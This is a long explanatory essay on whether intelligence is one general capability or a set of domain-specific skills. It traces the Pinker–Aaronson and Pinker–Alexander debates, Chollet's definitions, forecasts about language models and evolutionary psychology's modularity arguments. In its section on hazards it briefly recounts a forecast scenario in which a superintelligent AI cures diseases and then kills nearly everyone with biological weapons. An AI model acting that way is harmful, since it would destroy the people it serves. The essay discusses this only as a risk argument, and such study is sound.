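# Is intelligence one general capability or a set of domain-specific skills?

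## What "general" and "domain-specific" mean

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one general capability, which a person or machine can have more or less of, or a collection of separate skills and mechanisms, each suited to a particular kind of problem. Philosophers and psychologists argued about this in the human mind long before computer scientists argued about it in artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasts of what AI will do depend on the answer. If intelligence is one capability, a system with more of it should do better almost everywhere, and it makes sense to ask what happens when a machine has far more of it than any person. If intelligence is a collection, success at one kind of problem gives little reason to expect success at the next.

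IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of possible moves and replies. It could only play chess. The AI researcher François Chollet writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that neither the program nor the lessons its engineers drew from it carried over to anything but similar board games. A large language model, by contrast, is a program that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further to answer questions, reason and act. A single model can write computer code, translate between languages and prove theorems, including hard ones. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander noted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved Navier–Stokes, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow.

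A domain is a class of problems that share a subject matter and a standard of success, such as chess, grammar or protein folding. "General" and "domain-specific" each have several meanings, and people on opposite sides often have different ones in mind, so it isn't enough to call Deep Blue domain-specific and the language model general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the disagreement to terminology more than to evidence.

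### Three meanings of "general"

In the simplest sense, a system is general if it currently does well in many domains. This is *broad performance*, and an examiner can test for it by setting tasks from many domains and counting the successes. How the system acquired its skills doesn't matter, so a thousand separate programs behind one menu would pass if each did its own job well.

Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are of this kind. AGI is, roughly, an AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of human cognitive tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions require the versatility of a well-educated adult. A commentary in *Nature* in early 2026 argued that AGI had already arrived because language models show enough breadth and depth across many domains by the standard people apply to one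 another. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports and disputes this claim.

*Broad learning ability* is a different property, the ability to acquire skills in many domains where a system has none yet. A newborn child has a great deal of it but almost no broad performance, and the reverse is true of the thousand programs behind a menu. Chollet traces the two ideas to the founders of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. His definition doesn't require the tasks to be new to the machine, but a later paraphrase of John McCarthy's view has machines doing tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

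Learning ability also comes in degrees, and Chollet sets out a scale:

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because nothing that happens can be new to it.
- An image classifier that has trained on many photographs of cats and dogs can sort photographs it has not seen. That is local generalisation: new cases of a known task.
- A robot that could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee would show broad generalisation, since its makers could not have foreseen every kitchen.
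- Extreme generalisation means coping with entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, could do it.

His own definition of intelligence is how efficiently a system picks up new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

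The most demanding meaning is *universality*, or success in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. Most such environments look nothing like our world. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a formal definition of intelligence on this idea in 2007 and named it "universal intelligence" because they found human intelligence too limited to serve as the model. People are far from universal. Chollet points out that they do well at navigation and shape-packing puzzles in two dimensions, manage with difficulty in three, and are nearly helpless in four.

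Broad learning ability is easy to confuse with universality, and this distinction was central to a public dispute in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and at the time Meta's outgoing AI research chief, had said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis used "general" to mean an architecture that could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. This is the widest form of broad learning ability, but it does not require the system to do well everywhere with the resources it actually has.

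Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by two questions. The first is whether the system must *do* the tasks out of the box or be able to *learn* them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Someone who says "AGI" may mean any of the eight combinations.

### Three meanings of "domain-specific"

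*Domain-specific knowledge* is information that is useful in one domain but of little use elsewhere, such as standard chess openings or the case law on easements. Experts clearly have a lot of it.

A *domain-specific mechanism* is a process that works in only one domain because its inputs, rules or built-in assumptions fit that domain. It may be a learning mechanism. Chollet describes, but does not share, a long-standing view that evolution assembled the human mind from such special-purpose parts, each able to learn only what it is equipped to acquire. A *general learning algorithm*, by contrast, is one procedure that can acquire skill in many domains from data or practice, without being redesigned for each.

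A *domain-specific skill* is an already developed ability to do one kind of thing, such as playing chess. Deep Blue had this skill, and so do good human chess players.

A broad learner can produce a narrow skill. In his formal scheme, Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. Suppose a team runs a training procedure for games on one game and gets a network that can play only that game. The team can run the same procedure on a different game and get a different network. Anyone who looked only at the first network would think the training procedure was narrow too.

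The inference also fails in the other direction. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some wider ability to learn it, and their skill is fair evidence of that ability. A strong chess program's skill is not, because its engineers may have built the skill in directly.

A system can also stay specialised while its designers put less domain knowledge into it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, owed its accuracy partly to training and design choices specific to the task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that, as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build such a system, but that a system that concentrates on proteins will still beat one that does not.

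A person who trains as a lawyer and later learns carpentry has broad learning ability, at least over the range of things people learn. Almost all her knowledge is domain-specific, so knowing the rules of evidence will not help her cut a dovetail joint. Her skills are also separate, since a hand injury could end her carpentry but leave her legal skills intact. Her ability is not universal, because no amount of practice will let her pack boxes in four dimensions. She can therefore be general in one sense and specialised in several others without contradiction.

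Her case doesn't show which mechanisms did the learning, because two possibilities look the same from the outside. She may have used one general procedure to learn both trades, or she may have learned law mostly with specialised machinery for language and social reasoning, and carpentry mostly with specialised machinery for space and movement.

### How AI systems learn

Most of the AI systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are large sets of simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up numbers from the layer before, counting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. The network's weights determine how heavily each number counts, and whatever the network learns is stored in them. In the usual form of training, the weights start out random. The training program measures how far the network's output is from the right one, then shifts each weight slightly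 in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions, the errors become small.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage of training. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text that mixes court rulings, chess games and cake recipes. Pinker, speaking to the Harvard Gazette (2023), put the amount at half a trillion words, which would take a person 15,000 years to read at three words a second, eight hours a day. *Fine-tuning* is further training of the same network on a narrower set of examples or tasks. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which engineers could train further to write computer code. Likewise, a model that recognises images could become part of a self-driving car.

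In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trying things and becoming more likely to repeat what scored well, instead of by copying examples. OpenAI Five learned the team video game Dota 2 this way, playing the equivalent of 45,000 years, and beat top human players. But it had learned a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and Chollet records that within days of the system's public release, human players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

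A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with known answers or a known way of scoring them, which lets researchers compare systems easily and on equal terms. A high score is direct evidence of skill at those tasks but weaker evidence of learning ability, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge of the tasks or giving the system more practice at them. Chollet argues that a test of learning ability has to use tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system.

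The last term is *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10, though infinitely many rules produce those four numbers and then something else. All of these rules fit the data, so the learner needs a preference of its own to choose between them. Every learner therefore has some inductive bias, and having one does not make it domain-specific. That depends on how widely the assumption holds. An expectation that causes come before effects is useful almost anywhere, while an innate sense of direction in two-dimensional space helps with far fewer things.

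### The parties, and what each would have to show

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker holds that intelligence is a set of mechanisms for particular problems and that "general intelligence", as AI forecasters use the phrase, is not a coherent idea. He argued this in a 2022 exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, and returned to the argument in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and, in late November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). LeCun reaches a similar conclusion from a different premise, that human intelligence, the usual model for general intelligence, is itself highly specialised.

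On the other side, Aaronson thinks the idea of a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive domains, makes sense even without an exact definition. Alexander thinks each generation of language models is plainly more intelligent than the last, and that this trend will take them past human level. Hassabis argues that the human brain and large AI models are general, though Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI.

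Chollet takes a middle position. He accepts that intelligence can be more or less general, always relative to some range of tasks, but rejects the idea of absolute general intelligence.

The two sceptics make slightly different claims. LeCun and his co-authors want researchers to aim for a machine that can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. Such a machine would be extremely general by the standard of broad learning ability, but they object to calling it general.

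To be right in a way that matters for forecasts, Pinker and LeCun would have to show that, within the range of problems people care about, skill comes from separate mechanisms. Gains in one domain would then mostly stay there, and a machine that covers many domains would either lose to specialists or consist of separate specialist systems. Showing that no system can be good at everything would not be enough, because Hassabis already grants that any finite system has to specialise to some degree.

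Alexander and Hassabis need to identify a *general capability*, a property of a system that raises its performance across many domains at once, including domains for which nobody prepared it. A machine that does many things isn't enough, since a collection of separate programs does that too. To argue for superintelligence, Alexander also has to show that the property keeps growing past the human range. Aaronson has less to show, because in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* he counts a concept as coherent if we could recognise the thing on seeing it, and treats whether anyone can build it as an engineering question. Chollet needs a workable measurement that separates a system's efficiency at learning from the knowledge and practice its makers have given it.

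## Pinker's argument that general intelligence is not a coherent idea

In his November 2026 essay, Pinker traces his doubts about stories of AI catastrophe to his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He set out his argument about intelligence in a 2022 essay, after an email discussion of GPT-3. Two of the correspondents, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, had been finding silly mistakes in the model's output, and the group disagreed about whether larger versions would stop making them. Aaronson published Pinker's essay that June with his own response and Pinker's answer, and a second exchange followed in July.

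The essay separates the cognitive science question of whether people think and speak the way a language model does from the engineering question of whether making such models bigger will lead to AGI. A language model could be a poor theory of the human mind and still be a good route to a capable machine, just as an aeroplane can outdo a bird while working quite differently. Pinker therefore bases his case against AGI on what intelligence is, rather than on how GPT-3 differs from a brain.

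### The argument in five steps

Pinker has never laid the argument out as a numbered proof. Put together from the two exchanges with Aaronson, a 2023 interview and the September 2026 letter to Alexander, it runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. There are many goals and many environments, and a system's intelligence does not supply its goals. Natural selection or an engineer has to put them there.
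3. No physical system knows the laws of its world in advance. Knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment.
4. Any intelligent system is therefore a mechanism that solves some kinds of problem well and others badly.
5. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and no "wonder algorithm" that solves everything. "General intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not name any single thing.

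By "using information", Pinker means carrying out computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities in the world. "A goal" is usually several goals that the system has to trade off against one another. He uses basketball to show that what counts as intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a clever play under professional rules can be foolish under college rules.

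Pinker uses this definition to criticize existing definitions of AGI. On Aaronson's blog, he writes that most of them are either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" unexplained. The mystical definitions describe a machine with the power to solve any problem. He adds that no logician has ever specified what general intelligence would consist of. He accepts the general factor that IQ tests measure, but only as a statistic about differences among people, which he considers irrelevant to AI.

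Pinker also considers human intelligence a poor target for AI. Natural selection gave people a jumble of goals, including comfort, status, curiosity and the well-being of relatives, which engineers have no reason to copy. He thinks it would make more sense to build the best possible self-driving car, translator or protein-folding predictor, and the car wouldn't also need to be good at babysitting. He expects AI to produce "better and better gadgets".

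Pinker makes the same argument in the September 2026 letter. In the passage Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, then to clever people, and then to an all-knowing machine.

### What Pinker means by "incoherent"

In 2022 Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless". A year later, in the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?*, he called AGI "incoherent", just as a "general machine" is. He explained this criticism best with a comparison to Superman, in the second exchange that Aaronson published.

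Pinker thinks that "superintelligence" is a list of abilities with an imaginary cause behind it, like Superman's "superpower". Superman flies, sees through walls, hears from far away and survives almost anything. We can call this list "superpower" and recognise Superman by it, but it doesn't follow that one advanced physiology produces all the items. Steroids make athletes faster and stronger, but no dose will make them fly. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, using a different technology for each, and the idea of superpower didn't help them.

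Aaronson objected to the word "incoherent". Pinker had compared superintelligence to a miracle, a perpetual motion machine and a square circle, which don't all fail for the same reason. A square circle contradicts itself, while a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics rules out. If superintelligence resembles the perpetual motion machine, then it is coherent too, and Pinker needs to explain what in nature forbids it. Aaronson could not see what that would be. The width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a limited energy supply all restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if brains built under those constraints were near the limit of what is physically possible.

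Pinker then clarified that he considered superintelligence incoherent because it "corresponds to no single actual phenomenon in the world", not because it was a contradiction or, strictly, a physical impossibility. A concept can be incoherent in this sense even when everything it covers is real. Weeds, for example, exist, but they have nothing in common except that gardeners don't want them, so no botanist could isolate the weediness in a dandelion and breed for more of it.

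On this reading, Pinker's claim is that no single property causes success at many different tasks. That may be true, but establishing it requires evidence from people, animals and machines rather than definitions.

Aaronson answered the clarification by imagining a 19th-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably ask why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one "superpower" lay behind them all. A machine that can store and run any program does lie behind them all, but the sceptic would never have guessed this from the list alone. Pinker's comparison with a "general machine" has the same problem, because a general machine for processing information has existed since the 1940s.

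The story shows that a long list of different abilities is no evidence against a common mechanism, but not that intelligence has one. A computer needs a separate program for each of those jobs, and separate teams of engineers wrote them, so Pinker could call the computer general hardware that runs many gadgets.

Elsewhere in the July correspondence he stressed how hard each job is. Driving has a simple goal and only three degrees of freedom in its output, yet companies with every incentive to solve it had not done so, and "everything humans can do" includes an enormous number of such problems. He recalled that forecasters in the 1960s promised nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which physics allows but which would be very hard to build and barely worth having. He asked what economic reason there could be to duplicate a whole human being when it is already difficult to build a tool that does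 one thing well.

Aaronson replied that most of this concerned the timescale. The 19th-century sceptic would have given designers sound practical advice at the start of a century's work, but would have been wrong to conclude that the device they eventually produced made no sense. AI companies also seem to have found an economic reason for building general models that doesn't involve duplicating a person. Pretraining is expensive, and a company that has paid for it once can sell the same model to programmers, translators and lawyers.

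### From many goals to many intelligences

The argument is weakest in the move from the first four steps to the fifth, as Pinker's own basketball example shows. A player who is good enough to win under professional rules can also lose convincingly on purpose, because a deliberate near miss takes the same judgement of distance as a basket. The same player can manage a college game after an hour with the rulebook. Two goals and two sets of rules make four combinations, which Pinker would count as four intelligences. Which action counts as intelligent changes from case to case, but the player relies on the same set of skills in all four.

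A satellite navigation system is a simpler case. It has one procedure for finding routes and takes the destination as an input. There are millions of possible destinations, and nobody would say that the device therefore contains millions of route-finders. In symbols, a goal-seeking system computes

*plan* = *f*(*goal*, *knowledge of the environment*).

Steps 1 to 3 imply that the plan must change when the goal or the knowledge changes. They don't determine how many different procedures *f* a system needs. A single *f* with many inputs satisfies them, and so does a separate *f* for every goal.

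Pinker could reasonably reply that the navigation system has an easy task, since all its destinations lie on one map and every trip is the same sort of problem. Finding a route, calming a baby and predicting how a protein folds have much less in common, and each requires knowledge that is useless for the others. Step 3 matters here, and it is a good objection to the view that a machine could work out the whole world by pure thought.

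But step 3 doesn't favour specialised mechanisms. If knowledge has to come from observation, then a good way of learning from observation is useful in every domain, and one learning procedure could take in data about roads, babies and proteins. The available data would limit what it could do in each domain, but it would still be one procedure. A system also doesn't have to make every observation itself, since the text a language model learns from records many observations that people have already made.

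Pinker's premises establish that no system can attain every goal in every environment. This rules out universality, which Hassabis doesn't defend, but not broad learning ability or a general capability. To rule those out, Pinker also needs the premise that the methods and knowledge that serve one goal seldom serve another.

Pinker does make claims of this kind. In July 2022 he wrote on Aaronson's blog that the techniques behind AI's recent successes were useless for many of the remaining challenges, since nobody will cure cancer by training a network on half a trillion diseases and their cures. He told the Harvard Gazette that real intelligence is a set of algorithms for particular kinds of problems. These are factual claims about how minds and machines work, and his main reason for believing them about the human mind comes from evolutionary psychology. If they are correct, his conclusion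 follows, but the definition in step 1 does not support them.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence, so he gave the example of a machine that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would arrive at special relativity within hours and at general relativity a few days later. If the brain is a kind of computer, such a machine is possible in principle, because a simulation could reproduce Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way, but he wanted one clear case of something that almost everyone would call superintelligent.

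Pinker replied that the example put off defining the term, and that Einstein was brilliant only at certain things. His judgement in quantum physics was less impressive, and in the early 1950s he proposed a world government as the remedy for the danger of war. Bertrand Russell had a worse plan, in which the United States would threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government. Pinker argued that speeding up a mind gives you the same strengths and weaknesses sooner, so a faster Russell would have come up with the same plan in nanoseconds.

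Aaronson's example already partly answered this point. He had added simulated versions of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, of Jane Austen, and of Pinker himself, all running a thousand times faster and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. This group would have few of the gaps in Einstein's abilities. It would be a collection of specialists, much as Pinker says intelligence is, and would still outthink everybody else. So Pinker could be right that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms but wrong that nothing deserves to be called superintelligence.

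He also replied that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so raw speed is of little use in searching them. Suppose that each extra symbol in a theory doubles the number of candidates. A machine that runs a thousand times faster can then check theories only about ten symbols longer in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. Scientists make progress by looking in the tiny region where true theories are likely to be, which takes good judgement more than speed.

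In the comments Aaronson called this a "switcheroo". He had proposed speeding up a simulation of Einstein, which would already have Einstein's judgement about where to look. Aaronson is right, because the calculation about doublings applies to a machine that tries theories one after another, and neither Einstein nor a simulation of him would work that way.

Pinker's remaining point, that science also depends on particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials, holds up better. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a five-year trial. If a discovery needs four years of thought and six years of waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster cuts the four years to about a day and a half, but the discovery still takes six years. Aaronson had partly conceded this when he wrote that his Einstein would have to wait "an excruciatingly long subjective time" for results. Someone with better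 judgement could save some of the six years by choosing more informative experiments, but not all of them.

Mathematics has no such waiting time, so it is a fairly clean test of the argument about search. Pinker supposed in 2022 that AI would have to approach physics by training on billions of solved problems in the hope of picking up the patterns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's language model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

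No training set contained that proof, and there are far too many possible proofs to check one by one. A system trained largely on text can therefore learn where to look, at least when working with a mathematician. The result has no bearing on how fast a laboratory can work.

### The letters of 2026

The argument returned to public view on 20 September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later, writing that formal debates are a spectator sport and comparing himself to a duellist who fires his pistol into the ground. He apologised for any offence, repeated that he finds most AI doom scenarios "preposterous", and gave four arguments against them, starting with the one about intelligence.

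Alexander answered on 6 October that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and he expects the trend to continue past the human level. He accepts that the improvement will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a good reason why this should happen just below the human level rather than far above it.

Four days after Pinker's long reply in November, Robbins (2026) asked Alexander, "Smarter at what?" in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the novelist's voice. Robbins gives Pinker a point for calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir. Pinker had already used the phrase "all-powerful elixir" in 2022.

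GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, so Robbins's question is easy to answer for comparisons between GPT models. Similarly, a decathlete who beats another in all ten events is the better athlete however the judges weight the events, and we can say so without believing in a substance called athleticism. Alexander is therefore justified in ranking the models, and Pinker's definition gives no reason to reject his ranking.

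However, Alexander infers too much from the ranking. If a company improved a thousand separate skills every year, its models would also get better at all kinds of tasks, with no general capability behind the improvement. And comparing a model with a person is less clear-cut than comparing two models, because the model can be far better at some tasks while the person is still better at others. Models therefore pass the human level at different times on different tasks.

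Alexander tries to fill this gap by arguing that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. If so, the models are improving at something common to many tasks, which casts doubt on Pinker's missing premise.

### What Pinker expected, and what happened

Alexander also attacks Pinker's record, claiming that at each stage since 2019 Pinker has found it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. This overstates Pinker's skepticism. Alexander quotes his 2023 remark "I doubt it will improve exponentially", but in the Harvard Gazette the sentence continues "but it will improve". In the same interview, Pinker predicted that absurd answers would become rarer as human feedback improved the systems. He expected progress, though less than there has been.

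| What Pinker wrote or said | The position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Would each larger GPT avoid the blunders of the one before? "Perhaps, though I doubt it" (June 2022) | GPT-4 could do the simple sums that had defeated GPT-3, and GPT-5 could do harder ones, as Alexander points out |
| Nobody uses GPT-3 for email, articles or legal briefs, except to show off how well it can fake them (June 2022) | People use later models for all three |
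| AI that drives better than people is "years if not decades away" (July 2022) | Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities |
| Chatbots will improve, but probably not exponentially (February 2023) | A language model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reports |
| There will "probably always" be some challenges at which humans beat the machines (February 2023) | Still true of the AI systems on public release |

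Pinker's forecast about blunders was wrong, but he had already written in 2022 that even if larger models stopped making such mistakes, that would not show they were approaching AGI. His reason for the forecast matters more. He thought that GPT models lacked a "world model", meaning an internal representation of how things in the world behave, and that huge amounts of text could at best compensate for the lack.

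Pinker's favourite illustration in 2023 was a question about a woman called Mabel: if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., was she alive at noon? ChatGPT replied that the question didn't specify. Pinker thought this was because the model's training text had never spelled out that people live continuously and that the dead stay dead. Later models answer such questions easily. Either they learned the relevant facts from text that never states them outright, or they don't need those facts. In both cases, Pinker misjudged what this kind of mechanism could do. If even a careful observer can't tell from a mechanism's design which problems it will solve, step 4 is of little use for forecasting.

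Pinker gave a similar explanation for his remark about email and legal briefs, and this one weakens the argument more. He wrote on Aaronson's blog that GPT-3's built-in goal was to extend a text, whereas people use language to express and recognise intentions. He concluded that nobody trusted the program with real correspondence because it could neither take in nor express an intention. By February 2023 he was less strict, telling the Harvard Gazette that a machine might as well draft routine wills and divorce agreements. That June a New York judge fined two lawyers for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Pinker had warned about this kind of fabrication, but the case also showed that lawyers had begun to rely on the tool.

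In Pinker's defence, companies did more than make GPT-3 bigger. They trained its successors further to follow instructions, which amounts to giving them a new goal. But they gave this goal to the same network that had learned to predict text, kept what it had learned, and did not have to design a separate mechanism for handling intentions. The inference from many goals to many intelligences leaves out the possibility that one system can use what it has already learned to pursue a new goal.

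If self-driving cars are evidence either way, they support Pinker. His forecast of "years if not decades" was too loose to be proved wrong quickly, and Aaronson replied at the time that the best prototypes already seemed close to human drivers in safety, provided that they stayed within one well-mapped city. Today's self-driving taxi services look much like that description. Pinker's more interesting observation was that the progress had come from engineering aimed specifically at driving, not from an AI with a high IQ. A car that learned to drive mainly through general training, as a language model learns to translate, would count against him, but today's taxis depend on detailed maps and years of work on driving.

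The last forecast in the table is the one most closely tied to Pinker's argument. If intelligence is a set of mechanisms for particular problems, machines should continue to do better than people at some things and worse at others. That has been true so far, but the list of things people do better has become much shorter since 2023, and Pinker's premises don't imply a limit on how short it can get.

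### Many hazards or one

In his June 2022 reply on Aaronson's blog, Pinker wrote that people who think of intelligence as a single power worry about a single danger: a machine with a great deal of it that seeks to dominate everyone, or that carries out an order such as "cure cancer" with disastrous literalness. If intelligence is a mechanism, he argued, there are as many hazards as there are AI systems. A system built to replace workers may cause mass unemployment, one that sorts people may sort them unfairly, and swindlers may use one that deceives people. He expected each hazard to need its own mixture of policies and technical fixes, just as falls, fires and drownings do. Aaronson had just announced that he would spend a year at OpenAI working on an abstract theory of AI safety, and Pinker wondered whether any such theory would help with these hazards.

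In 2026 the two sides still disagree on this point. Pinker opens his November essay with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, one superintelligent system cures most diseases and then kills nearly everybody with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at between one in five and one in three.

The list of separate hazards is sensible and consistent with Alexander's position. The inference that there is no common hazard is weaker. It depends on the missing premise about goals and methods, because hazards are separate only to the extent that the systems behind them are. Even if that premise were true, it would not by itself rule out a catastrophe, since a machine that was superhuman only at designing viruses would be extremely dangerous.

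Pinker also wrote when he could picture a different program behind each hazard. A single language model can now replace a clerk, screen job applicants and write a fraudster's letters. Each use may well need its own rules, as he says. But if the model has a fault that its makers missed in training, the copies used for all three will have it too, and the place to correct it is the model.

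## Whether the human mind is a set of evolved special-purpose mechanisms

Evolutionary psychology explains mental abilities by the problems our ancestors had to solve to survive and have children. It is the source of Pinker's premise that methods and knowledge seldom carry over from one goal to another. The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, who did much to found the field, often compare the mind with the body. A heart pumps blood, a liver breaks down poisons, and no animal has one organ that does both. In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) see no more reason to expect two mental mechanisms to be alike than to expect the eye and the spleen to be.

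### Two kinds of module

Such a mechanism is usually called a "module", a term the philosopher Jerry Fodor brought into the debate with his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed nine typical features, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses in detail. A module handles a narrow class of inputs, works fast and starts up whether or not its owner wants it to. It occupies a fixed part of the brain, breaks down in a characteristic way and develops on its own timetable. Its outputs are fairly simple, and its owner can't observe its inner workings. The remaining feature, which Fodor considered the most important, is *encapsulation*, meaning that a module can't draw on information held elsewhere in the mind. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after you have measured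 them.

Fodor claimed that the mind has special-purpose mechanisms only for perception and language. He argued that deciding what to believe requires something much more general, because anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant. For example, a historian may use the date of an eclipse to work out when a battle took place.

Evolutionary psychologists extended modules from peripheral systems to central cognition, a position known as massive modularity, and loosened the definition of a module to fit. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines a module by its functional specialisation, meaning that evolution shaped it to do a particular job. It need not be fast, automatic or encapsulated. Barrett and Kurzban point out that skin, hair follicles and the liver are all specialised, though no single list of features covers them all. They also define a domain broadly, as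 any kind of input that a mechanism recognises by its form, so a system for judging number will accept whatever vision has already divided into separate objects.

A system like that can count sheep, coins or enemies. It does a specialised job, but on almost any subject matter. Barrett and Kurzban argue that even working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a moment, can be seen as modular. People use working memory for mental arithmetic, chess and gossip, and a better one would presumably help with all of them. A mind could therefore be entirely modular in this loose sense and still have general capabilities.

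David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two camps had misunderstood each other for decades because they meant different things by "modularity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives Jonathan Egeland's 2024 reply that most defenders of massive modularity require modules to be domain-specific as well as functionally specialised. Pinker's argument depends on this stronger claim that modules are also domain-specific.

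### The case against a purely general learner

Cosmides and Tooby first argue that special-purpose mechanisms are more efficient than general ones. Their example is vervet monkeys, which have a different alarm call for each of their three main predators. The monkeys climb a tree to avoid a leopard, look up or dive into bushes when an eagle comes, and stand up to search the grass for a snake. If they had only one call, listeners wouldn't know which response to make. This is a good reason to have three calls, but one mechanism could produce all three, just as one doorbell system can ring differently for the front and back doors.

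They also claim, more ambitiously, that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved, because it could not have kept our ancestors alive. They give three reasons, concerning success, knowledge and search.

Learning by trial and error requires a definition of error, and Cosmides and Tooby argue that no single definition works in every domain. Suppose a general learner discovers that sex leads to children. It might conclude that more sex is always better, and then make the mistake of having sex with close relatives. If it learned not to do that and generalised the lesson to avoiding relatives altogether, it would also stop helping them, which would be another mistake. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people need a separate mechanism for each domain whose standard of success is incompatible with those of other domains.

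Proponents of special-purpose mechanisms are right that a learner can't get all its goals from experience. Something has to make sugar pleasant and burns painful before trial and error can begin. But a single learning procedure can serve many innate likes and dislikes, just as programmers can apply one reinforcement learning algorithm to a new game by changing how it awards points. The likes and dislikes do require some special machinery. An aversion to sex with siblings, for example, works only if people can tell who their siblings are. So there is a good case that motives and the detectors that trigger them are innate, but the thinking people do to satisfy those motives could still be general.

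**Knowledge.** Some useful facts never show up within one lifetime. Nobody learns from a fatal snake bite, and it would take something like a long epidemiological study to discover that inbreeding harms children. Cosmides and Tooby make the point best with help between relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a tendency to help a relative can spread by natural selection only if it leads to help when

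*C* < *r* × *B*.

Here *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* is the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success. The term *r* is how closely the two are related, which is one half for full siblings.

Suppose that a favour would cost a woman 1 unit and bring her brother 1.5. Discounted by half for their relatedness, his benefit is 0.75, which is less than her cost, so selection favours women who refuse. But selection also favours brothers who press for help whenever half the sister's cost is less than their own benefit, and here 0.5 is less than 1.5. Their mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who encourage the favour whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. The people best placed to teach the woman when to help will therefore push her to help too much, and she can't observe the effects on later generations. Natural selection can find the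 right rule because it acts on alternative designs in huge numbers of individuals over thousands of generations.

This is a strong argument against a blank slate but a much weaker one for specialised reasoning, because, as the philosopher Richard Samuels pointed out, a general mechanism can use innate knowledge about a domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his alternative as a few general problem-solvers with access to a library of specialised programs. For example, evolution may have made it easier for people to learn that snakes are dangerous, but they may reason from that belief in the same way as from the belief that a shop closes at six.

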